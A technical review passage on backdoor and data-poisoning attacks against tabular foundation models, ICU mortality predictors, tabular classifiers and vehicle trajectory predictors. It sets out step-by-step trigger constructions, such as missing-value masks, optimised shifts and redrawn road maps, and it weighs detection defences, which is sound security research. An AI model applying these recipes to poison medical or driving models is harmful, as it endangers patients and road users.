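Attackers can plant a backdoor in some newer models through the data supplied at the time of use, rather than the training data. A tabular foundation model learns general patterns from many tables in advance, then reads a set of labelled rows, called the context, each time it makes predictions. Nassiri, Challa and colleagues (2026), in *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models*, altered 10 of the 2,000 context rows given to two such models, TabPFN-2.5 and TabICL. On two tables of network traffic, the models then classified between 96% and 100% of malicious rows containing the trigger as harmless.

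The attack does not change the model's weights, so inspecting the model alone would reveal nothing, and the defender has to inspect the context. A person could look through 2,000 rows, but each new context would need its own inspection. In the main test, the trigger set its columns to ten standard deviations above their averages, which any check for outliers would catch. Nassiri and colleagues deliberately chose a strong marker and left defences to future work, so it is still unknown how hard it would be to find a trigger with in-range values among 2,000 rows.

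### Trying every possible trigger

When the data has few columns, a defender who has only the finished model can try all the triggers. Suppose he tests 100 values in each of ten numerical columns. There are 10 × 100 = 1,000 possible one-column triggers. For three-column triggers, there are 120 ways to choose the columns and 100³ combinations of values for each choice, which gives 120 million triggers. The table compares these counts with those for image triggers, where each colour value has 256 levels.

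| Input | Trigger | Candidates |
|---|---|---|
| 10 columns | One column | 1,000 |
| 10 columns | Three columns | 120 million |
| 60 columns | Three columns | 34 billion |
| 32-by-32 colour image | One pixel, anywhere | 17 billion |
| Colour image | 3-by-3 patch in a known place | About 10^65 |

If the model makes a million predictions per second and the defender tests each candidate on 100 rows, the one-column search takes roughly a tenth of a second. The three-column search takes a little over three hours with ten columns and about 40 days with 60. The defender could shorten these searches by dropping each candidate after its first few failures. The search for the image patch would take far too long to finish, so detectors such as Neural Cleanse follow gradients instead of trying every possibility.

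However, trigger size matters as much as input size. A one-pixel trigger in a small image has fewer candidates than a three-column trigger in the loan table. An attacker who uses all ten columns of a narrow table raises the number of candidates to 10^20, which makes exhaustive search impractical.

Triggers made of the most common values are much quicker to search for. The defender has to try only one value per column, which leaves 120 candidates for ten columns. If the attacker may have used the most common values of a particular class, there are 120 candidates for each class, or 840 for the seven forest types. A small clean sample is enough to estimate the common values. These triggers are the hardest to spot among the training rows, but they are among the easiest to list if the defender guesses how the attacker chose the values.

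A complete list of candidate triggers does not show whether anyone planted one of them. Pleiter and colleagues found this when they ran a brute-force search on TabNet. They changed one column at a time, tried many values and recorded which classes the model then predicted for the test rows.

In one backdoored model, the planted trigger was a value of elevation. The search found that this value sent rows to class 4, the attacker's target, and that elevations near 500 sent every row to class 5, which the attacker had not targeted. In a clean model, the natural backdoor in elevation sent rows with high values to class 6. Each of these results would give a defender a working one-column trigger, but an attacker planted only the first.

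The search worked better when the planted trigger was in the slope column, which had little influence on the prediction. In a clean model, no value of slope controlled the output, so the planted value stood out. But a defender who does not know which column contains the trigger would also have to search elevation.

The loan table caused a similar problem with a two-column trigger, the lender's credit grade and its finer sub-grade. Changing the grade alone did not fully activate the backdoor, but even in a clean model, one sub-grade value put more than 90% of the loans in one class. A detector that looks for the smallest effective change would report this natural one-column trigger and miss the planted pair. Pleiter and colleagues conclude that larger triggers are harder for this kind of defence to detect, and that the defence might do slightly better on tables where no column dominates.

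These natural triggers come from informative columns, not from errors in the model. Elevation helps determine which trees grow on a piece of land, and a credit grade is the lender's own estimate of risk. Removing such columns would make the search results easier to interpret, but it could also make the model worse. Nassiri and colleagues dropped every column that could classify more than 97% of rows correctly with a single cut-off, because they suspected a shortcut or a leak of the answer. This removed seven of the 82 input columns in one traffic table and one of 115 in the other. Their models remained very accurate, but tables with fewer columns may lose more accuracy.

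A defender could instead ignore columns that control the output on their own and look for combinations of values that have little effect separately. This would exclude elevation and the sub-grade but keep a planted three-value trigger. It might still raise a false alarm on HIGGS, where three common values controlled nearly 90% of a clean model's answers. The remaining option is to run the same search on a clean model trained for the same task and compare the results, but a buyer who could train such a model might not need the suspect one.

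### Missing values as the trigger

An attacker can also hide a trigger in the pattern of empty cells in hospital records. In *Exploiting Missing Value Patterns for a Backdoor Attack on Machine Learning Models*, Joe, Park and colleagues (2022) attacked models that predict whether an intensive-care patient will die in hospital. The data came from MIMIC-III, a public collection of records from the Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center. Each input covers a patient's first 48 hours, with 17 variables such as blood pressure and height. Each patient therefore has 816 cells, of which 57% are empty on average.

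Before training, software fills each gap with the patient's previous value or, if there is none, with a default. It also produces a mask, a grid of ones and zeros that records which cells contain real measurements. The model receives the mask along with the values, because knowing what the staff measured improves its predictions. The attack uses the mask as the trigger:

1. The attacker chooses one mask.
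2. In some of the training records, he deletes the measurements that the mask marks as missing and fills the cells that it marks as measured, following the software's own rules.
3. He reverses the label, from survival to death or from death to survival.
4. He converts the records back to their raw form and releases them with the rest of the data.

The attacker later applies the same mask to the record of any patient whose prediction he wants to control. With a linear model, altering 0.4% of the training records gave the attack a 98% success rate. An earlier attack on the same kind of data needed to alter 3% of them.

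That earlier attack, in *Machine Learning with Electronic Health Records is vulnerable to Backdoor Trigger Attacks* (2021), changed measured values but deliberately left missing values missing. The paper reasons that an unrealistic pattern of missing values would make the poisoned data easy to detect. Weight, for example, may be measured only once during a stay, so a record with a new weight every hour would look wrong. A defender can check this constraint even though no one has written it down as a rule.

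Joe and colleagues tried to satisfy the constraint by learning it. Random masks with the right share of gaps looked visibly different from real ones, so they trained a variational autoencoder on masks from real patients. This is a neural network that learns to generate new examples resembling its training data. To check the generated masks, they set a similarity threshold that half of all pairs of real masks exceed, and 45% of pairs made of one real and one generated mask exceeded it too. At a lower threshold, the figures were 75% for real pairs and 81% for mixed pairs. By this measure, a generated mask resembles real masks about as much as real masks resemble one another.

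They conclude from the similarity scores, without a trial with inspectors, that a person inspecting the data would be very unlikely to notice the attack. That is plausible for someone who looks at one record at a time. But every poisoned record in an attack has the same mask, an obvious weakness that the scores don't measure, and a defender could find these records by sorting the masks. In a training set of 10,000 records, a poisoning rate of 0.4% would give 40 patients with the same pattern of gaps across all 816 cells. Two clean records might match if both are nearly empty, but 40 detailed matches with the same label would be hard to explain.

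The filled cells could also reveal the attack. When the trigger mask marks an empty cell as measured, the attacker has to fill it with either the previous reading or the default. The altered record may then show the software's default diastolic blood pressure, exactly 59.0, as a measurement. An adaptive attacker could add small variations to these values. He could also fix only some of the cells in the mask and let the others vary, although the model might then need more poisoned records to learn the trigger.

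Model inspection would be much harder. Recording 17 variables every hour for two days gives 816 values, so there are 2^816 possible masks, or about 10^245. This is far more than the number of possible contents of the image patch, and too many to search exhaustively. A defender would have to search with gradients or guess which masks an attacker would consider realistic.

The attack had little effect on predictions for clean records at poisoning rates up to 2%. At 5%, performance on clean records fell when the attacker wanted dying patients classified as survivors. Only 13.5% of the training records were deaths, so poisoning 5% of the whole set meant altering more than a third of the deaths. Ordinary performance tests can therefore reveal heavy poisoning of a rare class, but not poisoning at 2%.

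Joe and colleagues also tried to limit the backdoor to patients weighing more than 80 kilograms. They added the trigger to some lighter patients' records without changing the labels, which trained the model to respond to the trigger mainly in heavier patients. This worked less well for two of the four model types when the aim was to hide deaths. Where it works, it would hinder detectors such as STRIP, which rely on a trigger working on any input.

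The simplest defence is to withhold the mask from the model. Joe and colleagues acknowledge that their attack is difficult against models that do not use the mask. But the hospital would lose the accuracy the mask provides, and might not remove the trigger completely. The software repeats a carried-forward value exactly from hour to hour, so a model could still learn part of the pattern of gaps from the numbers.

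## Tabular classifiers with triggers optimised to look normal

A trigger made of three fixed values repeats those values in every poisoned row, so a defender can find it by counting combinations of values. Tajalli, Koffas and Picek avoid this repetition in *CatBack*, presented at the security conference NDSS in February 2026. Their trigger is a shift that the attacker calculates once and adds to each row, so different rows end up with different values. They report that the attack evades most of the six defences they tested, but some of the tests used tables on which the detector could not have succeeded.

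### One shift for every column

An attacker can make a pixel slightly brighter, but there is no such thing as a slightly larger "married". *CatBack* therefore turns each category into a number based on how often it occurs. If the most common category in a column appears *c*max times, a category that appears *c* times becomes

(*c*max − *c*) / (*c*max − 1)

The most common category gets 0 and rare ones get values close to 1. A small offset separates categories that are equally common. In the paper's example, categories A, B, C and D appear 50, 50, 30 and 20 times, so their values are 0, 0.01, 0.41 and 0.61. If the shift in this column is 0.4, rounding to the nearest category turns A and B into C, and C into D. D is already at the top of the range, so it doesn't change.

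With every column in numerical form, the attack has four steps:

1. The attacker trains a model on the converted table.
2. Starting from zero, the attacker adjusts the shift δ by gradient descent so that the model assigns rows from other classes to the target class *t*.
3. The attacker adds δ to a random share of the training rows, cuts off any value outside its column's range and labels the rows as the target class.
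4. A lookup table turns the numbers back into categories, and the attacker releases the data in their original form.

For a row *x*, with *x′* as the row after the shift, the second step minimises the average of

−log *f*ₜ(*x′*) + 0.1 · |*x′* − mode|₁ + 0.1 · |*x′* − mode|²

The first term is small when the model *f* assigns a high probability to class *t* for the altered row. The other two measure how far the row lies from the mode, the list of each column's most common value. Tajalli and colleagues say the middle term limits the number of columns the trigger changes. As written, though, the term depends on how close the values are to the mode, not on whether they were changed, so the trigger may change many columns.

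Tajalli and colleagues attacked TabNet, SAINT, FT-Transformer and XGBoost on five tables: Adult Census Income, Bank Marketing, Forest Cover Type, HIGGS and a credit card fraud table. XGBoost combines many decision trees, which have no gradients to follow, so the researchers calculated the shift on TabNet and used it to poison the data for XGBoost. At a poisoning rate of 2%, the attack succeeded on between 88% and 100% of triggered rows, depending on the table and model. On the census table, where the earlier trigger of three common values had mostly failed, it succeeded on at least 93%.

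They also uploaded the poisoned tables to Google's Vertex AI, a cloud service that chooses and trains a model automatically. The attack succeeded on 97% to 100% of triggered rows, and the service gave no warning about the data. Google does not publish details of any defences the service uses against poisoning, so the test shows only that an ordinary customer would not have been alerted.

The success rates may not be due to poisoning alone, because the optimiser searches for a shift that already pushes a clean model towards the target class. The trigger is therefore partly a natural backdoor that the attacker finds and then strengthens. The main results cover only poisoned models, so they do not show how well the shift would have worked without poisoning. Using a partly natural backdoor could also help the attack evade detection, as with the trigger of three common values on HIGGS.

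### Rows that are too ordinary

The clearest evidence of stealth in *CatBack* comes from two general outlier detectors. Isolation Forest cuts the data at random and flags rows that only a few cuts separate from the rest. DBSCAN finds dense groups of rows and flags rows outside them. The table shows what each flagged in the training data at a poisoning rate of 2%.

| Detector | Table | Poisoned rows flagged | Clean rows flagged |
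|---|---|---|---|
| Isolation Forest | Adult Census Income | 0 of 520 | 520 of 25,528 |
| Isolation Forest | Forest Cover Type | 0 of 9,296 | 9,296 of 455,513 |
| DBSCAN | Adult Census Income | 94 of 520 | 14,204 of 25,528 |
| DBSCAN | Forest Cover Type | 2,123 of 9,296 | 63,079 of 455,513 |

Isolation Forest did worse than chance. It flagged 520 rows in the census dataset and 9,296 in the forest dataset, and none of them were poisoned. Flagging the same number of rows at random would have caught about 10 and 186 poisoned rows, respectively. This suggests that the poisoned rows looked more ordinary than the clean ones, an effect that penalising triggers for straying from common values should have.

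In the census table, DBSCAN also flagged poisoned rows less often than clean ones (18% versus 56%). Deleting every flagged row would raise the poisoned share from 2% to 3.6%. In the forest table, DBSCAN did slightly better than chance, flagging 23% of poisoned rows and 14% of clean ones, but about 97% of the rows it flagged were clean.

If poisoned rows are more typical than clean ones, a defender could reverse the test and look for too many rows close to the most common values. Nobody has tried this on *CatBack*. The test would also flag clean rows for people with typical jobs and incomes, so the defender would need to know how many such rows to expect.

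A constraint check might work better, because neither outlier detector tests whether a row is possible. *CatBack* keeps each column within its range but does not enforce relations between columns. In HIGGS, seven features must agree with the other 21, and shifting them separately would usually break that agreement. In the forest table, the attack treats the 44 yes-or-no columns separately. The most common value in every soil column is "no", so the penalty could favour a row with no soil type, which a defender could find by adding up the 40 soil columns.

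An attacker who expected this check could evade it by combining the soil columns into one column with 40 categories before calculating the shift, so that every altered row had exactly one soil type. For HIGGS, the attacker could recalculate the seven dependent features, although that might weaken the trigger.

### Spectral Signatures and attempts to remove the backdoor

Tajalli and colleagues gave Spectral Signatures the true poisoning rate and chose the settings they considered worst for the attacker. The method still failed in more than three quarters of cases. In most cases, the scores in the target class looked much like those in the other classes. The test covered one target class and at most 15 combinations of table and neural network, so the percentage is based on few results.

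Fine-Pruning had mixed results. The researchers deleted up to 90% of the neurons in the feed-forward layers of FT-Transformer and SAINT, then retrained each model for five passes through the data.

| Table | Attack success after pruning, FT-Transformer | Attack success after pruning, SAINT |
|---|---|---|
| Bank Marketing | 23% | 100% |
| Adult Census Income | 25% | 84% |
| Credit card payments | 0.2% | 91% |
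| HIGGS | 64% | 78% |
| Forest Cover Type | 99% | 66% |

For FT-Transformer, the defence worked on three of the four two-class tables but failed on the fourth, which was the largest, and on the seven-class forest table. Tajalli and colleagues suggest that a simple task uses few neurons, so pruning can remove the backdoor without affecting much else. That may be right for FT-Transformer, but SAINT kept most of the backdoor on every table, so the choice of network mattered at least as much as the data. On the forest table, pruning also reduced FT-Transformer's accuracy on clean rows from 96% to 79% without removing the backdoor.

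Tajalli and colleagues also tested the attack after retraining the models on changed data. In a quarter of the columns, they replaced categories with the rarest one and shifted and stretched the numerical values. They applied this drift to all the test rows and a quarter of the training rows, then trained the models again. TabNet's attack success rate fell to 19% on the census table and 24% on the forest table, while SAINT's stayed at 99% and 92%. They propose scheduled retraining as a way to remove triggers over time. However, the drift also changed the rows that carried the trigger at test time, so the weaker attack on TabNet may not be due to retraining alone.

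### Which Neural Cleanse and Beatrix results count

*CatBack* reports that Neural Cleanse and Beatrix never detected the attack. But four of its five datasets have only two classes, which fixes the Neural Cleanse index near 0.6745 whether or not the model has a backdoor. Eleven of the twelve backdoored two-class models scored between 0.664 and 0.675, and the other scored 0.37. *CatBack* treats these scores as a sign that the backdoored models look normal, but they result from how the index is calculated for two classes.

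Beatrix has the same problem when it judges whole classes. It measures how strongly the inputs assigned to each class separate into two groups, then compares the classes using the same kind of index, with a threshold that Ma and colleagues set at *e*², or about 7.4. None of the two-class models in *CatBack* could have reached that threshold. *CatBack* reports the index as a logarithm. Eleven of its twelve two-class results are −0.394, the logarithm of 0.6745, and the other is far lower.

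The results for the seven forest types do count as evidence. The next table converts the Beatrix scores back from logarithms.

| Model | Neural Cleanse, backdoored | Neural Cleanse, clean | Beatrix, backdoored |
|---|---|---|---|
| FT-Transformer | 0.003 | 0.009 | 0.67 |
| SAINT | 1.52 | 0.67 | 0.96 |
| TabNet | 0.005 | 1.91 | 1.12 |
| Threshold | 2 | 2 | 7.4 |

Both detectors missed all three backdoors. Lowering the Neural Cleanse threshold would not have helped, because a clean model had the highest score. The scores near zero are probably for the target class alone, since the smallest of seven masks cannot score below 0.6745. If so, the target's mask was close to the median size and would not have stood out. This is plausible for a trigger that shifts many columns a little, because Neural Cleanse looks for a large change in a few places.

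The evidence that *CatBack* evades these two methods comes from three models trained on one table, with one target class and one poisoning rate. Tajalli and colleagues also attacked a ten-class table of poker hands, which would have been a good second test, but they tested only Fine-Pruning on it.

Two other tests could provide evidence for the two-class tables. Beatrix can also judge each input separately, which works with two classes. The detector by Xiang and colleagues handles two classes by checking whether a change that works on one sample also works on others. One of the triggers it was designed for is a fixed change added to the whole input and clipped to the valid range, almost exactly as in *CatBack*. But *CatBack* chooses a shift that already works on many rows in a clean model, so the detector might flag clean models too.

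### A small table made the attack harder

The tests in *CatBack* offer some of the best evidence that a small dataset can help the defender. Spectral Signatures did best on Bank Marketing, the smallest table at 11,162 rows, where it found most of the poisoned rows. That table had at most 223 of them, fewer than any other table, so a larger number of poisoned rows does not explain the result.

Tajalli and colleagues think the reason is the size of the shift. In a small table, few rows lie close to the boundary between classes, so the attacker needs a larger shift to push a typical row across it. A larger shift makes the attack more effective but leaves a stronger trace inside the network. When they calculated the shift from only the half of the rows nearest the target class, the poisoned Bank Marketing rows became harder to remove.

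They also tested the attack when the attacker had only 10% of the data. Each cell shows the attack success rate with all the data, followed by the rate with 10%.

| Table | Rows | FT-Transformer | SAINT | TabNet | XGBoost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank Marketing | 11,162 | 100% → 61% | 100% → 81% | 88% → 52% | 97% → 83% |
| Adult Census Income | 32,561 | 100% → 91% | 93% → 93% | 97% → 88% | 100% → 95% |
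| Credit card payments | 284,807 | 100% → 99% | 100% → 100% | 95% → 99% | 100% → 100% |

On the two larger tables, forest and HIGGS, the rate stayed above 99% for every model. The smaller the table, the more the rate fell. Ten per cent of Bank Marketing is only about 1,100 rows, which may be too few to find a shift that works on the remaining rows, while 10% of the credit card table is more than 28,000.

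The number of columns does not follow the same order. The census table has the fewest, 12 against 15 for Bank Marketing, yet the attacker lost less there. The tables also differ in task difficulty and class balance, so dataset size may not be the only cause. Repeating both tests on the forest table cut to 11,162 rows would settle much of this question.

A small dataset does little to hinder an attacker who controls the whole table. With that control, the attack on Bank Marketing succeeded on at least 88% of triggered rows. A small dataset seems to help the defender mainly when the attacker is one of many contributors and the defender can inspect the training data.

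### No agreed measure of a noticeable change

Researchers can estimate how noticeable a change is in images with measures based on human vision, and in speech with the signal-to-noise ratio, but tables have no accepted equivalent. *CatBack* proposes combining how close each value is to the original with how well the relations between columns are preserved. Assessing those relations would often require an expert, for example to say which medical measurements should change with age.

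Research on attacks that fool clean models offers other candidates. *TabAttackBench* (2025) uses four measures:

- **Sparsity:** how many columns change.
- **Proximity:** how close the altered row is to the original.
- **Deviation:** how much the changed values differ from their original values.
- **Sensitivity:** whether the attack changes sensitive columns.

*Crafting Imperceptible On-Manifold Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Data* (2025) defines "deviation" differently, as a departure from the statistical patterns of the whole dataset. It argues that distance measures designed for images are inadequate for tables because they ignore correlations between columns and the boundaries between categories. In its example, a standard image attack applied to the Adult census table produced rows that visibly departed from the original data.

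These measures could rank the same two triggers in opposite orders. A trigger of three fixed values scores well on sparsity, but it repeats the same combination across thousands of rows. The *CatBack* shift may change most columns and still keep the rows close to normal patterns. Someone reading rows one at a time might prefer to measure sparsity, while someone running statistics on the whole table needs to measure closeness to normal patterns.

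According to *Investigating Imperceptibility of Adversarial Attacks on Tabular Data* (2024), sparsity is meaningful only within one dataset, because the number of columns varies between datasets. It therefore cannot show whether a trigger is easier to notice in a table with 12 columns than in one with 54, or in a table than in an image.

### Models that read the table at prediction time

Tabular foundation models such as TabPFN and TabICL take labelled rows, called the context, as input with each prediction, so an attacker can plant a backdoor in those rows. When Nassiri and colleagues moved their trigger to other columns, it still succeeded on at least 91.7% of triggered rows in one traffic table and 96.7% in the other. The trigger never worked on their XGBoost model, but they trained that model on clean data, so this does not suggest that decision trees are safer. *CatBack* succeeded against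 XGBoost on every table.

Nassiri and colleagues also tested an attacker who could choose which genuine, correctly labelled rows entered the context but could not alter them. They filled up to 20% of the context with rows close to the opposite class, and accuracy barely changed. This was the most realistic form of tampering they tested, and the least effective. The attacker was trying to cause general errors and had no trigger, so the result does not rule out a backdoor made only of genuine rows.

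*Targeted In-Context Poisoning of Tabular Foundation Models* (Alparslan, 2026) studied an even smaller change. The attacker knows which row the model will classify, such as his own loan application, and places an exact copy with the wrong label in the context. The attack shows how little an attacker may need to alter, although it is not a backdoor because it has no trigger that works on other rows. Across 30 two-class tables, one copy reversed 53% of TabICL's correct predictions and 65% of TabPFN's. Three copies reversed 94% and 97%. Performance on other rows hardly changed, so a general accuracy test would not reveal the attack.

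One poisoned row in a context of 2,400 is far too few for a method that looks for a cluster of unusual samples. But the defender knows which row the model is about to classify and can search the context for copies of it. Alparslan found every poisoned row this way, but also raised false alarms on about 2% of clean test rows. At that rate, if an attacker targeted one prediction in a thousand, there would be about 20 false alarms for each real one. Duplicates are also much more common in some datasets. Nassiri and colleagues found that 41% of the rows in one of their traffic tables were exact duplicates, and removed them before their tests.

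An adaptive attacker could avoid the duplicate check by changing one value slightly. Alparslan acknowledges this and did not test near-copies. A defender might still find them in TabPFN, which predicts by a weighted vote of the context rows. When a single poisoned copy reversed a prediction, it received 31% of the vote on average and was usually the most influential row. A near-copy might also receive an unusually large weight, but so might a genuine row that closely matches the input.

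The context may also change after the prediction. If the model reads directly from a live database, the attacker can delete the poisoned row once it has worked, and a later inspection will not find it. Alparslan recommends recording the context behind each prediction, which is easy for 2,000 rows. *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models* (2025) reports that TabICL can handle up to 500,000 rows and 500 columns, and recording contexts of that size would take much more storage.

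## Trajectory prediction, where maps and motion limits constrain the data

Most tables have few rules linking one column to another, so an attacker can often change a row without creating an impossible combination of values. Vehicle paths follow many more rules. A car cannot jump sideways or drive through another car, and a map shows where the road is. Messaoud and colleagues suggested that strict rules give the defender an advantage. If that is true anywhere, it should be true for vehicle paths.

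A trajectory predictor forecasts the path of a nearby vehicle, called the target vehicle, and a self-driving car plans its own path around that forecast. The nuScenes dataset gives positions twice a second, so the predictor's input, two seconds of past movement, contains only four or five points per vehicle. The forecast covers the next six seconds. Many predictors output several possible paths because a driver at a junction may turn or go straight.

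A trajectory predictor outputs a path rather than a class, so an attack has no obvious success rate. Researchers instead measure the average error, the mean distance between the predicted and correct paths, and the final error, the distance between their end points. On clean data, the predictor that Messaoud and colleagues attacked had an average error of 3.5 metres and a final error of 7.8 metres, which is more than the width of two lanes. A backdoor that shifts a forecast by only a metre or two therefore looks much like the model's ordinary mistakes.

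### Triggers that a car can drive

That predictor was Autobot, a neural network that uses attention to weigh how vehicles and roads affect one another. The attacker alters some of the training recordings, giving one vehicle a trigger movement and replacing the target vehicle's real future with a false path. Later, the attacker performs the trigger movement near a car that uses the model, so the movement must be safe to drive. The false path is only a forecast, so it only has to be roughly drivable, but an absurd one would stand out in the training data.

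Messaoud and colleagues tried four kinds of trigger, with braking as the false path:

- **Spatial:** a vehicle 25 metres ahead of the target vehicle or behind it.
- **Temporal:** a vehicle anywhere nearby that brakes, or that slows down, speeds up and slows down again.
- **Behavioural:** a second vehicle that copies another vehicle's movements.
- **Composite:** a vehicle that brakes at a chosen position.

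Position alone made a poor trigger because cars in ordinary traffic are often in the same place. With 10% of the recordings altered, the forecasts missed the attacker's path by an average of 5.6 to 5.9 metres, compared with roughly 8.4 metres for a model that had never seen a trigger. At 30%, the miss fell to about 3.4 metres, but the error on clean recordings rose to 3.9 metres. Braking at a random position worked even less well, with a miss of 4.1 metres at 30% and a clean error above five metres, which the model's owner would probably notice. The slow-fast-slow pattern, which is rare in the real data, had a miss of 2.9 metres and a clean error of 3.8 metres. The copied movement worked best, with a miss of 2.4 metres at 30%, but the attacker would need two cars driving in step.

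The composite trigger needs only one car, and altering 5% of the training recordings was enough to plant it. The trigger vehicle drove behind the target vehicle, where it should have little influence on the target's path. When the false path showed the target braking, adding the trigger raised the average distance between the forecast and the target's real path from 3.5 to 6.7 metres, and the final distance from 8.1 to 16.4 metres. For a right-hand curve, the average distance rose from 3.5 to 4.6 metres and the final distance from 8 to 11.7 metres. The error on clean recordings increased by less than a metre in both cases.

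A backdoor may be harder to detect in a predictor that outputs several paths instead of one. Researchers usually score only the best path, so if a predictor outputs five, a backdoor that distorted the other four would not change the score on clean data. Messaoud and colleagues left a detailed study of this possibility for later.

Checking data against the physical limits on motion can expose a carelessly designed trigger. In the braking trigger, a vehicle with initial speed *v* travels *v*(*t* − *t*²/4) in *t* seconds. It therefore decelerates at *v*/2 and stops after two seconds. At 30 km/h, the deceleration is 4.2 m/s², which any car can manage. At 80 km/h, it is 11.1 m/s², more than ordinary tyres can deliver even on a dry road. A simple check on deceleration would therefore catch the trigger in fast traffic, but the attacker could evade this check by braking more gently or using a recording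 of their own driving as the trigger.

### Off-road checks and masking

Messaoud and colleagues' first defence compares the recorded paths with the map. Even in clean data, about 5% of the recordings count as off-road, so a defender who discarded them all would lose around 1,600 clean training recordings. When the attack used a curve as the false path, the off-road share rose to 9% at a poisoning rate of 10% and to about 17% at 30%. When it used braking, the share fell to 4% and 3% at the same rates, because a vehicle that slows down along its original path stays on the road.

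The two figures for the curve fit an estimate that is not in the paper. If clean recordings leave the road as often as before, about 45% of the altered ones must leave it at both poisoning rates. At a poisoning rate of 1%, only 5.4% of all recordings would leave the road, too close to the normal 5% to raise suspicion. The check might still help a defender choose which recordings to inspect, because about one in 12 off-road recordings would be altered, compared with one in 100 in the whole dataset.

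The second defence, masking, hides part of the data during training and is meant to stop the model from learning the trigger. Messaoud and colleagues hid each vehicle other than the target with a probability of 75%. At a poisoning rate of 10%, forecasts made with masking were 7.5 metres from the attacker's path, only a metre closer than those of a model without a backdoor. The average error on clean data rose by about 10 centimetres. At a poisoning rate of 30%, however, the backdoor remained mostly effective, and masking increased the distance from the attacker's path by only 80 centimetres.

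Two other forms of masking were weaker. Keeping only each vehicle's last position increased the miss by two metres at a poisoning rate of 10% and by 30 centimetres at 30%. Hiding a random half of each vehicle's past increased it by 50 centimetres at 10% and by 10 centimetres at 30%. A defender who does not know the trigger cannot measure any of these effects to check whether masking has worked.

### Reading samples with and without clustering

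The third defence helps a person inspect the data by hand. Messaoud and colleagues used *k*-means to group 9,041 recordings by the shape of the target vehicle's future path. For each group, they calculated how many recordings a person must inspect to have a 99% chance of seeing an altered one. If half of a group is altered, inspecting seven is enough, because the chance that none of them is altered is 0.5⁷, which is less than 1%. Even at a poisoning rate of 5%, the total across all groups was fewer than 200.

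Random sampling is a simple comparison that the 2023 paper does not calculate. If the poisoning rate is *p*, the chance that *n* random samples are all clean is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For a 99% chance of seeing at least one altered sample, *n* must be at least ln(0.01) / ln(1 − *p*). The last column of the table applies the same formula to off-road recordings alone, using the estimate that 45% of curve recordings leave the road.

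| Poisoning rate | Random samples to inspect | Off-road recordings to inspect (curve only) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 44 | 7 |
| 5% | 90 | 12 |
| 1% | 459 | 53 |
| 0.01% | about 46,000 | about 5,100 |

At 5%, a person needs only 90 random recordings. The bound of 200 in the paper's plot is also a total across all groups for a 99% chance, so the two numbers are comparable and the bound does not show a saving. In an April 2024 version of the study, Messaoud and colleagues changed their conclusion and reported that none of off-road detection, masking and clustering beats manual inspection of random samples. That seems right for clustering, and for off-road detection when the false path is braking. When the false path is a curve, the estimate suggests that combining the map with manual inspection could save a lot of work, but it rests on only two published percentages.

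Clustering saves effort only if it concentrates the altered recordings. Suppose it produces ten groups of equal size and puts all the altered recordings in one of them, but the defender does not know which. At a poisoning rate of 5%, half of that group is altered. For a 99% chance of finding an altered recording, the defender has to inspect seven recordings from each group, or 70 in total, compared with 90 if he picks at random. At a rate of 1%, he has to inspect 44 from each group, or 440 in total, compared with 459. The published calculation also uses the true share of altered recordings in every group. A real defender would not know these shares, so he would not know when to stop inspecting.

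The number of random samples a person must inspect to find a poisoned one depends only on the poisoning rate, so it is the same for vehicle paths, photographs and loan applications. Messaoud and colleagues tested no rate below 5%, or about 1,600 training recordings, and manual inspection is easy at such rates. It would be of little use at 0.01%, the rate that was enough for one attack on the forest table. In nuScenes, that rate would mean three altered recordings, and a person would have to inspect about 25,000 of the 32,186 to have a 99% chance of seeing one.

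All these figures assume that people recognise every altered sample they inspect. If they recognise only half, the number of samples they must inspect at a 5% poisoning rate rises from 90 to 182. A sticker on a stop sign is easy to see, but a car braking in city traffic looks normal. A path that leaves the road is easier to spot, so map and motion limits may help people as well as automatic checks.

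### An attack that redraws the road

Pourkeshavarz, Sabokrou and Rasouli (2023), in *Adversarial Backdoor Attack by Naturalistic Data Poisoning on Trajectory Prediction*, found a way to keep the false path on the road, which is to move the road. Their attack has four steps:

1. The attacker picks the vehicle nearest the self-driving car and makes small changes to its past positions. He searches for the changes that most mislead a model of his own, within the limits of how a car can move.
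2. He gives the vehicle a false future, such as a turn towards the self-driving car.
3. He bends the lanes on the recording's map until the false future follows a lane in the right direction. He also shortens any path that is too long for a car to cover on the new road in the available time.
4. He adjusts the bend so that training on the altered recording changes a model in much the same way as training on the trigger would.

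The result looks like a car driving normally on a winding road. Pourkeshavarz and colleagues say the trigger movement is not directly visible in the training data, so looking for strange driving would not reveal it.

The researchers altered 5% of the training data in nuScenes and Argoverse, and designed the attack using a different model from the one they attacked. In the strongest case, on Argoverse, the attacked model's average error on clean data rose only from 0.66 to 0.75 metres, but with the trigger it reached 3.67 metres. They count an attack as successful if the trigger makes the backdoored model's error more than a metre larger than a clean model's, and 91% of the attacks met that standard. It is looser than the usual attack success rate because the forecast does not have to match the attacker's chosen path.

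The smaller dataset, nuScenes, offered no clear protection. It has about 32,000 training sequences, compared with 206,000 in Argoverse. Measured by final error, the attack succeeded in 83% to 93% of cases on nuScenes and 80% to 93% on Argoverse. The comparison is rough because the victim models differ and the Argoverse forecasts cover only three seconds. Limiting the attacker to half of the Argoverse data also made little difference, lowering the success rate against the most vulnerable model from 91% to 86%.

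Pourkeshavarz and colleagues first tested a defence that limits unusually large training updates and adds noise to them. It reduced the attack's success rate from 91.1% to 88.5% for one model and from 78.6% to 74.0% for another. They explain that the altered roads, which are rare but realistic, do not disturb training enough for the defence to remove their effect.

The supplement to the conference version, *Adversarial Backdoor Attack by Naturalistic Data Poisoning on Trajectory Prediction* (2024), adds two defences. Smoothing the vehicle paths before training reduced the attack's success rate to 88.4%, or to 64.1% when the attacker left out the bent roads. Smoothing also raised a clean model's error from 0.66 to 0.78 metres. For the second defence, the researchers plotted the latent representations of clean and poisoned recordings in two dimensions and saw no separate clusters, but they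 did not measure how well a detector such as Spectral Signatures would do.

An off-road check would not help much against this attack, because the attacker designs the recordings to pass it. The check uses the map supplied with the recording, and the attacker has changed that map. With the settings in the paper, a straight lane swings 11.5 metres to one side over 33 metres and returns over the next 33. A defender could detect this change by comparing the map with an independent one of the same streets, without knowing the trigger. Pourkeshavarz and colleagues did not test this comparison. It would fail if the attacker could also alter the independent map, or if the dataset did not record where each scene took place.

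### Traffic controllers with triggers that obey physics

Some driving models have very small inputs, so they offer a better test of the claim about few features. In *Stop-and-Go*, Wang, Sarkar and colleagues (2020) attacked a controller that a self-driving car uses to prevent traffic jams. In their simulation, 21 vehicles drive around a 230-metre ring road, and waves of braking form on their own. One self-driving car learns by trial and error to remove the waves by adjusting its speed. The trigger consists of three numbers: the car's speed, the speed of the vehicle ahead and the gap between them.

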